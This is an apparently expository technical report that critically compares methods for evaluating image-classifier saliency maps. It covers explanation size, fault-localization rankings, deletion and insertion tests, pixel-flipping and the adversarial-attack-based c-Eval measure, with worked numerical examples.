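- c: pixel masked, label kept
- d: pixel masked, label lost.

Four established formulas turn these counts into a score. In an invented example, 1,000 copies keep the label "dog" and 1,000 lose it. A pixel on the dog's face is visible in 800 of the copies that keep the label and 300 of those that lose it. A pixel on the collar is visible in 900 and 450, and a pixel of grass in 500 and 500.

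| Formula | Definition | Face | Collar | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | a / √((a + c)(a + b)) | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.500 |
| Tarantula | [a/(a + c)] / [a/(a + c) + b/(b + d)] | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Zoltar | a / (a + b + c + 10000bc/a) | 0.0011 | 0.0018 | 0.0001 |
| Wong-II | a − b | 500 | 450 | 0 |

All four formulas rank the grass last, but Ochiai and Zoltar rank the collar first, while Tarantula and Wong-II rank the face first. Each formula therefore gives its own ranking and often its own explanation size.

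In the table, a copy that keeps the label counts as a failing test, since the label is the outcome to explain. The 2020 version of the paper swaps these roles. Read literally, its definitions give the face pixel an Ochiai score of only 0.29, below the grass, and would reverse the ranking. Anyone who implements the method from the text needs to swap the roles back.

The counts are most informative when many copies keep the label and many lose it, so the software adjusts the share of pixels it masks. It masks a smaller share after a copy loses the label and a larger share after a copy keeps it. In the 2020 experiments, it starts by masking a fifth of the pixels, changes the share by a sixth each time and makes 2,000 copies. Sun and colleagues chose these settings by experiment and acknowledge that the settings may fit their own tests too closely.

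### The comparison with SHAP

The 2019 comparison used MobileNet, a network small enough to run on a phone. Sun and colleagues ranked each picture's pixels with Protozoa and with SHAP, measured the explanation sizes and plotted the share of pictures explained at or below each size. Protozoa did better, but two features of the design gave it an advantage.

Protozoa used all four formulas on each picture and kept the smallest of the four sufficient sets, while SHAP had only one ranking. Keeping the smallest of several results lowers the average size even if no single formula is better than SHAP. If the size for any single ranking were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 40%, the average would be 20%, but the smallest of four independent results would average 8%. The real advantage was probably much smaller, since all four rankings come from the same counts and resemble each other.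 Keeping the smallest makes sense for someone who only wants a small sufficient set, but a comparison of ranking methods should fix one formula in advance or give SHAP four rankings as well, for example with different baselines.

Protozoa's other advantage comes from masking. It ranks pixels by masking them and checking whether the label stays the same, and explanation size is measured by masking pixels in the same way and checking whether the label returns. SHAP does not look for the point at which one label overtakes another. The comparison shows that Protozoa is good at finding pixels that keep a label under its own kind of masking. To support the broader claim that its maps are better, Sun and colleagues would have needed to repeat the measurement with a baseline not used in the ranking, such as a blur.

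### DeepCover and five other methods

In 2020 Sun and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, and called the tool DeepCover. They compared it with SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, RISE and Extremal Perturbation on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, using the network VGG16. For nearly 40% of the pictures, DeepCover's explanation contained at most 10% of the pixels, or about 5,018. They describe this as twice as good as the next best method, Extremal Perturbation, which implies that Extremal Perturbation met the same limit for about 20% of the pictures.

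This is stronger evidence than the 2019 comparison because it covers more competitors. The result against RISE is the most useful, since RISE also ranks pixels by random masking and so shares part of DeepCover's advantage. Unlike RISE, DeepCover records whether the label survives rather than the confidence, and it also counts the copies in which a pixel is masked. But DeepCover also masks individual pixels instead of larger areas, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the formula.

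The masking problem remains, and it is unclear whether the problem with the four formulas also remains. The published algorithm takes one formula at a time, but the paper does not state how the four results were reduced to one size per picture.

Sun and colleagues also tested how much DeepCover depends on the number of masked copies. Reducing it from 2,000 to 200 increased the average explanation by 3% of all the pixels. They considered this a small change, but it is about 1,500 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, and it would make an explanation covering 10% of the picture nearly a third larger.

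### How size varies between classifiers

Kelly and colleagues used the same ranking method, ReX, with different classifiers. ReX, a later tool from the same line of work, divides a picture into four random rectangles and runs the classifier with each combination of them visible. It then further divides the rectangles in combinations that keep the classification. It averages the results of 20 random starts to rank the pixels, then restores them in order as before. Chockler and colleagues, who developed ReX, report that it gave smaller explanations than the other tools they tested.

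Kelly and colleagues applied ReX to 15 networks, three from each of five families. The table shows the range within each family for 500 ImageNet pictures with known correct labels.

| Family | Average size | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% | 87.2–90.0% |
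| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% | 80.0–84.0% |

Explanation size depends on the classifier as well as the map. With the same method and pictures, the average explanation for one network was five times as large as for another. Explanation sizes can therefore be used to compare two methods only if the classifier, pictures and masking are the same for both. DeepCover's result on VGG16 cannot be compared with a newer method's result on another network. Sizes can differ even between networks with similar names. In Chockler and colleagues' ImageNet tests, ReX's explanations averaged 3.3% of the pixels on ResNet50, but 13% to 14% on the three versions of ResNet152.

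The sufficient sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between sets from the best network in each family, from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets). The average overlap ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. For a picture of a seashell, four of the sets clustered around the upper part of the shell, but the set for ResNet152 was elsewhere.

It is not clear whether a small average is a good sign in a classifier. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network relies on details peculiar to its training pictures. They also suggest that the sizes reflect how well a network handles masked pictures, which are unlike the ones it was trained on. If so, Inception's large sets may reflect its response to masking more than how much of an ordinary photograph it uses. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

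For all 15 networks, misclassified pictures needed more pixels on average than correctly classified ones. After allowing for differences between networks, Kelly and colleagues estimate the increase at 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. A smaller check on 50 pictures from another collection, Caltech-256, gave 3.3 points. Misclassified pictures may be harder to classify, for example because the object is partly hidden, and this could explain the increase. The analysis did not control for difficulty.

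Kelly and colleagues propose comparing the size of a prediction's explanation with the sizes for earlier correct and incorrect predictions, as an additional check on the prediction. The difference between the two groups looks too small for this to work well. For the largest EVA network, the average was 5.2% for correct predictions and 6.5% for incorrect ones, and sizes vary widely from picture to picture. In Chockler and colleagues' tests on ResNet50, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the average. Kelly and colleagues accept that the practical implications may be limited.

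### Whether smaller explanations are better

Sun and colleagues warn that their own measure has a weakness, because a smaller explanation is not necessarily better. They cite a 2017 study by the psychologist Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues as evidence that people prefer some redundancy. According to *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, participants in that study read real-world questions, such as why China's population was not falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. Some saw an explanation based on exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural areas, some saw one based on longer lives and on wealthier couples paying the fines, and others saw the two combined. People generally rated the combined explanations higher.

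Other psychological research suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* describes an experiment in which participants preferred to explain a woman's weight gain, fatigue and nausea by pregnancy rather than by three separate causes. It concludes that people tend to prefer simple explanations in laboratory studies and complex ones in studies in natural settings, and that they want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains.

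None of this research involved pictures, and its relevance to pixels is limited. Zemla's participants preferred explanations with more causes, which is not quite the same as preferring redundancy. A second cause for a population trend adds information, whereas a redundant pixel is by definition not needed to keep the label.

Dabkowski and Gal give a more direct example, a picture of several seals. The smallest region sufficient for the classification showed part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident that this was a seal, but they thought a person would struggle to recognise it. A larger region would have helped a person, although the classifier did not need it.

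Sun and colleagues answered the objection to explanation size by adding further tests, including some with a known right answer. They also cited the psychological evidence to argue that it may be no disadvantage if their sufficient sets are not minimal. That argument is hard to reconcile with comparing methods by explanation size, because if some redundancy is good, a method that needs 12% of the pixels may be no worse than one that needs 10%.

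Chockler and colleagues defend size as a measure of how much unnecessary information an explanation contains. They think a good explanation shows what the model uses, even if a person finds it unintuitive. They add that ReX's explanations are already so small that shrinking them further would not be useful. Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid the word "explanation" and leave open whether their sets would help a person.

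Chockler and colleagues' answer deals with the preference for redundancy if the user is a developer looking for faults, since what people like doesn't matter for that purpose. But it assumes that the sufficient set is what the model used, and a classifier can use more than it needs. Dabkowski and Gal had to take out a much larger region of the same picture to remove the evidence for "seal" than the region that was sufficient for the label. The other seals also supported the label, but an explanation that left them all out would get an excellent score for size.

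The same difficulty arises in Sun and colleagues' example of a man in a cowboy hat. The network Xception labelled the picture "cowboy hat", but DeepCover's sufficient set lay on the face instead of the hat. Sun and colleagues took this as a flaw in the network's reasoning. The result is a useful warning about what the network learned, because it shows that the face was enough to produce the label, but the network may still have used the hat when it was visible.

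A map that properly credits every piece of evidence can get a worse size than one that doesn't. Suppose a picture contains two dogs, each made up of two patches, and the classifier outputs the label when both patches of either dog are visible. All four patches then have the same Shapley value, so their order is arbitrary. In a third of the possible orders, the first two patches belong to the same dog and are enough to restore the label. The other orders need three patches, so the average size is 67% of the patches. A map that ranks one dog's patches first gets 50%, although the classifier treats both dogs alike.

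Explanation size also doesn't depend on how pixels are ranked below the stopping point. If the label returns after the top 10% of pixels, shuffling the other 90% of the ranking doesn't change the size. Two maps with the same explanation size can therefore rank most of the pixels completely differently.

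## Changing the top-ranked pixels until the label changes

Sun and colleagues' other proxy starts from the complete picture and damages it, instead of restoring pixels to a masked one. In the 2019 experiment with MobileNet, Sun and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Set pixels to black, starting at the top of the ranking, and run the classifier on the result.
2. If the label changes, stop, count the picture as an adversarial example and record how many pixels it took.
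3. If 10% of the pixels are black and the label is still the same, give up on that picture.

If a ranking is good, changing its top pixels should produce many adversarial examples, with few pixels changed in each, because changing the pixels that matter most should change the label soonest.

SHAP's ranking produced fewer adversarial examples than almost all of the fault-localization rankings, but the gap was smaller than for explanation size. This may be partly because the adversarial comparison was fairer. It counted each formula's results separately, whereas the size comparison used the best of Protozoa's four attempts.

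Another reason is that changing a label usually requires masking far fewer pixels than must stay visible to keep it. In the later tests of DeepCover on VGG16, nearly 40% of the pictures kept their label with at most 10% of the pixels visible, but 60% lost it after at most 2% were masked. When even a mediocre ranking changes the label early, a better one has little room to improve.

The label changes as soon as one other label scores higher, whereas restoring it from a black picture requires enough visible pixels for it to outscore every other label. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show that removing a set of important pixels makes the network ResNet50 label a ladybug "leaf beetle" and a washbasin "toilet seat".

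### Needed pixels and sufficient pixels

Explanation size tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for the label, and the blackening test checks whether they are necessary. A set of pixels S is necessary if masking only S changes the classifier's label.

Sufficiency and necessity are closely related if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that restoring more of the picture never removes the label. Masking S then changes the label exactly when S contains at least one pixel from every sufficient set. If S contained no pixels from one of these sets, that whole set would stay visible and the classifier would still assign the label.

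This explains why breaking the label is usually easier than keeping it, and when it isn't. Suppose a dog covers ten patches and the classifier needs all ten. Keeping the label takes ten patches and breaking it takes one. If a picture instead shows ten seals, each in its own patch, and any one is enough for the label "seal", keeping the label takes one patch and breaking it takes ten. The photograph of seals that Dabkowski and Gal examined is an example.

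When a picture contains two copies of an object, the tests can disagree about which of two maps is better. Suppose a picture shows two dogs, each covering five patches, and the classifier outputs "dog" whenever all five patches of either dog are visible. One map ranks every patch of the first dog above those of the second, while the other alternates between the two dogs.

| Ranking | Patches needed to keep the label | Patches needed to break it |
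|---|---|---|
| One dog, then the other | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Alternating between the dogs | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The first map scores better on explanation size and the second on the blackening test. Neither result shows that one map is more faithful, because the classifier treats all ten patches alike.

Real image classifiers are not monotonic. In a picture that ResNet50 labels "ladybug", Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that is sufficient for that label on its own. Restoring at most 20 more pixels changed the label to "adolescent newt". A label can therefore change while a sufficient set is still fully visible, and the pixels masked just before the change need not have been evidence for the original label.

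One response is to look for a set that is both sufficient and necessary, which Kelly and Chockler call complete. For the washbasin, the smallest sufficient set they found kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole picture. The complete set reached about 0.76, and masking it changed the label to toilet seat. To match the original confidence as well, they needed 82% of the picture, because some of the remaining pixels lowered the confidence. The three criteria therefore give different counts of the pixels that matter, even for one picture and one classifier.

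### Whether a blackened picture is an adversarial example

An adversarial example in the usual sense misleads the classifier but not a person. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tested whether people were misled by asking 349 Mechanical Turk participants to name handwritten digits. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those in which the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of those in which it had changed more.

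Sun and colleagues' limit of 10% is below that threshold, but their pictures might not pass the same check. The attack on the digits brightened extra pixels and left the strokes in place, whereas blackening the top-ranked tenth of a photograph could cover a dog's entire face. If a person can no longer name the breed either, the classifier hasn't made a real mistake, because the pixels needed to identify the breed are gone.

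Blackening changes few pixels but changes each of them a lot. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels where every colour value is halfway between black and full brightness, blackening 2% of the pixels is a change of about 27, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by one of the 255 steps of brightness, which nobody would notice, is a change of about 1.5.

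Black is also rarely the most effective colour for an attack, and a different attack can change which map scores best. In the three-pixel model from the start of the report, the score is 5A + B − 2C, and the classifier gives the label when the score is above zero. The original pixel values are A = 0, B = 0.8 and C = 0.3, so the original score is 0.2.

| Permitted change | Shapley ranking (B, A, C) | Gradient saliency ranking (A, C, B) |
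|---|---|---|
| Blacken pixels in ranked order | 1 pixel | 3 pixels |
| Set pixels in ranked order to any value from 0 to 1 | 1 pixel | 2 pixels |
| Change only the top pixel, by any amount | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.04 |

Blackening A does nothing because A is already black, and blackening C raises the score because C counts against the label. An attacker who can choose the pixel's new value would brighten C instead, so gradient saliency needs one fewer pixel. In the last row, the attacker can also give A a negative value. Real pixels can't have negative values, but the formula still works with them, and gradient saliency then performs best by a clear margin.

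Sun and colleagues concede that a stronger attack might favour SHAP. Their result therefore supports only the claim that the fault-localization rankings are better at finding pixels that change the label when blackened.

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* defines a test with a stronger attack. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) fixes the set S of relevant pixels and looks for the smallest change, confined to those pixels, that alters the label:

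ε(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ is zero outside S

Here f(x) is the predicted label and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A lower value is better, since a small change to the pixels that matter should be enough to alter the label. c-Eval is based on the same search over all the other pixels, where a higher value is better.

This makes the measure depend on the search instead of on the choice of black. A weak search will find a larger change than necessary, and the error may differ between maps. The measure also favors maps that rank easily exploited pixels highly, whether or not those pixels contributed to the original label.

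### DeepCover's masking test

In the 2020 version of the paper, the test masks the top-ranked pixels until the label changes and measures how many that takes. With DeepCover's ranking, masking at most 2% of the pixels changed the label for 60% of the pictures. The second-best method, Extremal Perturbation, needed 4% to reach the same share. On VGG16's pictures, the difference is about 1,000 pixels.

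Sun and colleagues describe the masking test as a way to quantify the redundancy in their explanations, but it doesn't measure redundancy directly. Redundancy depends on how the classifier responds when the rest of the picture is masked, and this test leaves the rest visible. In the picture of two dogs, the five patches of one dog contain no redundancy, yet masking all five doesn't change the label.

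The test may also favour rankings that scatter their top pixels. *RISE* warns that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, in which slight changes to pixel values cause large changes in confidence, so it uses coarse masks with soft edges. In an extreme example, Dabkowski and Gal computed a mask that changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stopped the classifier from recognising the cat. They call such masks very poor explanations because the mask itself introduces misleading evidence.

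DeepCover ranks individual pixels, while Extremal Perturbation searches for a region. If DeepCover's top 2% of pixels form a speckled pattern, some of its advantage could come from that pattern rather than from the importance of the pixels. Masking the same number of pixels in the same pattern elsewhere in the image could test this.

### Pixel flipping

Researchers had been changing top-ranked pixels to test attribution maps for several years before Protozoa. Bach and colleagues, who developed layer-wise relevance propagation, flipped the pixels of black-and-white pictures one at a time. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder, Bach and colleagues extended this to colour photographs and to small regions of pixels.

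They divide the picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replace the squares with random colours, starting with the most relevant. Each square covers 0.157% of the picture, so the 100 squares they replace cover 15.7%. They record the label's score after every step and compute the area over the resulting curve:

AOPC = average over pictures of [ 1/(L + 1) × Σ from k = 0 to L of ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ]

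L is the number of steps, f is the label's score, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k replacements. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3 in two steps, the value for that picture is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. A higher value means a faster drop and a better map.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections and repeated the random replacement ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three, followed by deconvolution, another method that works backwards through the network. Gradient saliency did worst, and on the SUN397 collection it did worse than a random order of squares. The researchers suggest this is because the classifier was trained on a different collection, MIT Places, so its gradients were unreliable on the SUN397 pictures.

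Changing pixels in any order eventually lowers the classifier's score, so a steep curve could mean that the map is good or that the classifier is fragile. Comparing the curve with one from a random order helps distinguish the two. On the two collections of scenes, the methods beat the random order by much less than on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so it matters less which pixels are changed first.

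Samek and colleagues chose random colours because they consider a region highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they think a test should not depend on one specialised way of removing information. An adversarial attack changes the pixels in a very particular direction, so they see no contradiction between the poor result for gradient saliency and the success of attacks that use gradients. The gradient shows how to change the whole picture to lower the score, which is a different task from finding the regions the classifier needs.

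### The deletion and insertion tests

*RISE* introduced the best-known versions of both tests in 2018, alongside its masking method. These versions measure the label's probability through the whole ranking instead of stopping when the label changes.

For the deletion test, the software sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the resulting probability. It then plots the probability against the share of pixels removed and computes the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. For the insertion test, the software starts with a blurred copy of the picture, restores the original pixels in the same order, and computes the area again. Here a larger area is better.

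One can compute the area by adding up strips between neighbouring points, each as wide as the step and as high as the average of the two probabilities. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the complete picture and then 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the software removes successive quarters of the pixels. The deletion score is

0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0) ≈ 0.21

If a second map gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, its score is about 0.34. If the label changes when its probability falls below 0.2, it changes at the same step for both maps, so a test based only on the label would rate them equally. Their areas differ because the area also depends on the confidence at each step.

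*RISE* reports these averages on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE comes first in every column, but its lead over LIME in the deletion result on VGG16 is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. The lead is 0.0034, and the standard deviation over three runs of RISE is 0.0025.

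The two tests use different baselines. Insertion restores pixels to a blurred canvas, because on a plain one they can form misleading shapes with sharp edges, such as an oval that the classifier labels a balloon. Blurring works poorly for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail of a small region from its surroundings. *RISE* uses a constant colour for deletion because the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This makes deletion close to an adversarial attack. Sun and colleagues' adversarial test has the same aim, and a map can achieve it without showing what the classifier used.

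*FRInGe* (2026) follows the same protocol but uses a blurred reference for both tests. Each pixel in the reference is the average of a square about a tenth as wide as the picture (23 pixels for a 224-by-224 picture). *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists three choices that affect the results: how many pixels to change at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to record the confidence in the predicted label or in the correct one. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the deletion test's ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement value.

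The areas cover the whole ranking, including the part below the stopping point that explanation size ignores, but in practice this helps only a little. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) observes that the first steps largely determine both scores. In the example above, the first half of the ranking supplies 94% of the deletion score, and shuffling the last quarter would have almost no effect on that score.

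The two scores can also favor different kinds of maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, since a spread-out map adds useful secondary information to a blank picture. This would explain why RISE, with its smooth maps, does so well on insertion, while the paper's own method leads on deletion. The paper argues that deletion is the better test because the altered pictures stay closer to the original, whereas insertion begins with a picture unlike it. That argument is reasonable for the first few steps of deletion, but the picture is completely black by the end of the test.

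### Attacks that choose pixels with a saliency map

Papernot and colleagues used saliency maps for attack instead of explanation. Their goal was to make a network read a handwritten digit as some other digit t, chosen in advance, by changing as few pixels as possible. For every pixel i, they compute how the output for each digit would respond if the pixel became brighter, and combine the results into a score:

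S(i) = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × | Σ over j ≠ t of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ |

Fₜ is the output for the target digit. The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the sum of the other outputs. Few pixels avoid both effects alone, so the software looks for pairs. Suppose one pixel would raise the target's output by 5 and the sum of the others by 0.1, and another would lower the target's output by 0.5 and the sum of the others by 6. Each scores zero alone, but together they raise the target's output by 4.5 and lower the sum of the others by 5.9.

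The software sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the map and repeats until the network predicts t or 14.5% of the pixels have been changed. It succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. The successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784. Recomputing the map gives this attack an advantage over Sun and colleagues' test, which follows one fixed ranking even after the pixel changes have altered how the classifier responds.

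Papernot and colleagues also tried darkening pixels, which is closer to what Sun and colleagues did, and the success rate fell to 64.7%. This supports the view that black is often a weak choice, although pictures of digits are already mostly black, so there are fewer pixels to darken.

A map that works very well for an attack may still be a strange explanation. Many of the pixels that the attack brightens are likely to be empty background, and a black pixel has a Shapley value of zero when the baseline is black. But empty background can be evidence. Samek and colleagues point out that the missing strokes on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. Filling in those pixels would change the label, but a test that paints pixels black can't show that they matter, because they are already black.

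## Attacking only the pixels outside the explanation

c-Eval, which Vu and colleagues introduced in 2019, reverses the attack on the top-ranked pixels. The software holds the explanation's pixels at their original values and searches for the smallest change to the rest of the picture that alters the label. If the explanation contains the pixels that mattered, the others should have little influence, so the change should have to be large. The search can brighten pixels as well as darken them, so the empty background beside a handwritten 3 can count as evidence.

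Let e be the set of pixels in the explanation, f(x) the label for picture x, and δ the change to the picture. Then

c(e) = min ‖δ‖₂ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every pixel i in e

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared changes. A higher value is better. The formula in the 2019 text only lets pixel values rise, although the gradient attacks in the same text also lower them. The version that Vu and colleagues published in 2021 allows both.

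The score of an empty explanation, c(∅), is the size of the smallest ordinary adversarial change. If the explanation contains the whole picture, the attack has no pixels to change, and the score is infinite by convention. Adding a pixel to an explanation can never lower its score, because the attack then has fewer pixels to change. A method could therefore improve its score by adding pixels at random. To prevent this, Vu and colleagues compare only explanations of the same or similar size, in most experiments the top-ranked 10% of the pixels.

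Each score is also divided by c(∅), because some pictures are much closer to another label than others. Suppose leaving the explanation's pixels untouched raises the smallest change needed to alter the label from 0.2 to 0.3 on one picture and from 2.0 to 2.2 on another. The increase is larger on the second picture, but the ratio is higher on the first, at 1.5 compared with 1.1. Without the division, pictures that are hard to attack would dominate the average.

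### Searching for the smallest change

To find δ, Vu and colleagues modify the Carlini-Wagner attack, an established method for finding small adversarial changes. It minimises

D(x, x + δ) + λ · l(x + δ)

D is the distance between the two pictures. The penalty l, weighted by λ, is positive while the original label remains and zero or negative once it has changed. The software starts from an initial change δ and adjusts it in many small steps, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.

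The simplest way to keep the explanation unchanged is to ignore the gradient for its pixels at every step. Vu and colleagues found that this can slow the search considerably, because explanations tend to include the pixels with the largest gradients. They instead create search variables only for the pixels outside the explanation and insert the results into a full-sized picture with zeros everywhere else.

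Vu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a photograph that Inception-v3 labels "Bernese mountain dog". A LIME explanation covering about 10% of the pixels scored 0.6297, and a dummy explanation consisting of a square of the same size in the centre of the picture scored 0.6154. They regard LIME's higher score as the expected result, but it is only 2.3% higher. A central square also isn't a very weak baseline, since photographers often put their subject in the middle.

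Both scores are upper limits, so a weak attack makes an explanation look better than it is. The attack found a change of size 0.6297 that works, but a better search might find a smaller one, and LIME's true score could be below the square's.

The changes are tiny. If a change of 0.63 were spread evenly over the unprotected part of a 299 by 299 pixel picture, the usual input for Inception-v3, each colour value would shift by about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. c-Eval therefore avoids the objection that blackening destroys what a person would need to recognise the object. But it measures how the classifier responds to changes nobody would see, which may have little to do with how the classifier uses the picture's visible content.

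Because the Carlini-Wagner attack is slow, Vu and colleagues use two faster attacks in most of their experiments. The gradient sign attack shifts every unprotected pixel by the same amount in a single step. The iterative version takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. On the photograph of the dog, LIME scored 1.3120 and the square scored 1.2962 with the first attack. With the second, they scored about 0.98 and 0.97. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank to about 1%, while the choice of attack changed the scores by up to a factor of two.

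Vu and colleagues report a strong correlation between scores from the faster attacks and scores from the Carlini-Wagner attack for 30 explanations. That supports using the faster attacks to separate explanations with very different scores, but not explanations with scores as close as these two have.

### The score for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, c-Eval has an exact formula. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the label's score exceeds its rival's, and let w contain the weights of that difference. A change δ alters the label once it lowers the difference by m. Only pixels outside the explanation can contribute, so only their weights, w_out, matter. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of size ‖δ‖₂ can lower the difference by at most ‖w_out‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂. The change must therefore be at least m/‖w_out‖₂, and δ = −m w_out/‖w_out‖₂² has exactly this size. Hence

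c(e) = m / ‖w_out‖₂

if no pixel reaches the limit of its brightness. With more than two labels, one computes this for every rival and keeps the smallest result.

Dividing by the score of the empty explanation removes the margin:

c(e)/c(∅) = ‖w‖₂ / ‖w_out‖₂ = 1/√(1 − s)

Here s is the explanation's share of the summed squared weights. An explanation with 75% of that sum scores 2. For a fixed number of pixels, the best explanation contains those with the largest absolute weights. Gradient saliency ranks pixels this way for a classifier with two labels and a single score. The pixel values affect only the margin, which is the same for every explanation. On a linear classifier, the Shapley ranking can therefore at best tie with gradient saliency, whereas it is guaranteed to win on explanation size.

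The gradient sign attack can change the order of two explanations even here. With n − k unprotected pixels, it gives m√(n − k)/‖w_out‖₁, where ‖w_out‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights rather than the square root of the sum of their squares. An invented classifier, for example, takes four mid-grey pixels, D, E, F and G, with weights 6, 4, 4 and 1, and has a margin of 0.95.

| Explanation | Weights outside it | Exact c-Eval | Gradient sign attack |
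|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 4, 1 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| D and G | 4, 4 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| E and F | 6, 1 | 0.156 | 0.192 |

D and G are a better explanation than E and F by the exact measure, but the low-compute attack reverses this ranking. When G, which has a weight of 1, is outside the explanation, the attack changes it unnecessarily and so overestimates the change needed.

Real networks are not linear, but Vu and colleagues suggest that many are nearly linear close to a given picture. For a linear classifier with one rival label, squaring the formula gives

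1/c(∅)² = 1/c(e)² + 1/c(rest)²

where c(rest) is the score when the explanation and the rest of the picture swap roles. They say this held approximately for many pictures, and they show it for one photograph on three networks. However, they used the gradient sign attack for two of the three, VGG19 and ResNet50. With that attack, the equation fails even for a perfectly linear classifier unless the weights inside and outside the explanation have the same average size. Only the result for Inception-v3, where they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, is a proper check, and an agreement between three numbers does not establish that a network is linear.

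### Experiments on digits and photographs

The largest experiment used 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and two classifiers from earlier papers. Vu and colleagues compared eight methods: SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a reference picture back through the network), Integrated Gradients, a simplified layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and gradient saliency. They report that SHAP scored exceptionally well, and that there was a clear difference between the group of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM and the five methods that work backwards through the network. The relative scores were similar for both classifiers and for both attacks that need little computation.

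A second experiment tested SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT on 700 photographs from the Caltech101 collection, using the classifier VGG19. Because LIME scores segments, the researchers added up the other methods' pixel scores within each segment and kept enough top-scoring segments to cover about 20% of the picture. SHAP again did very well, and Grad-CAM did much better than it had on digits. But adding up scores by segment favours large segments and discards the ranking of individual pixels, so the result is weak evidence about the detailed maps that SHAP produces.

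Vu and colleagues judge c-Eval by whether it ranks the methods in the expected order. They took that order from earlier studies, including Lundberg and Lee's experiments with people, which favoured SHAP over LIME, and the DeepLIFT paper's test on digits, in which guided backpropagation and gradient saliency ranked below the other backward methods. Yet they argue in their introduction that a "small set of human-based experiments" cannot guarantee an explanation's quality. If those experiments are too limited to rank the methods, agreement with them is weak evidence for c-Eval.

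Some of the expectations were also flexible. The researchers expected Grad-CAM to do badly on low-resolution digits and well on photographs, and they say DeepLIFT did worse on photographs partly because they had not calibrated its reference picture. They also compared their results with DeepLIFT's own test, which erases pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Both tests ranked the methods in the same order, except that DeepLIFT's position differed on two of the three digits tried.

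Another experiment does not rely on a ranking that comes from people. LIME estimates its scores from random samples, so more samples should give more accurate estimates. Vu and colleagues divided a photograph into 100 segments and ran LIME with 100, 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 samples. c-Eval rose with the number of samples, but only slightly after 4,000. This is useful evidence that c-Eval detects noise in a map, though it comes from one photograph. The experiment cannot show that accurate LIME estimates identify what the classifier used.

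c-Eval relies on adversarial attacks, so its scores might reflect weaknesses peculiar to one network. To test this, Vu and colleagues trained three copies of LeNet, a small network for recognising digits. They trained one normally and made the other two harder to fool by also training them on adversarial examples, with changes of up to 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Using LIME explanations of 4,000 digits, they found that c-Eval scores on the ordinary network had correlations of 0.765 and 0.764 with scores on the other two. They call this fairly high, given that the explanations for the ordinary network shared on average less than 75% of their pixels with those for either of the others.

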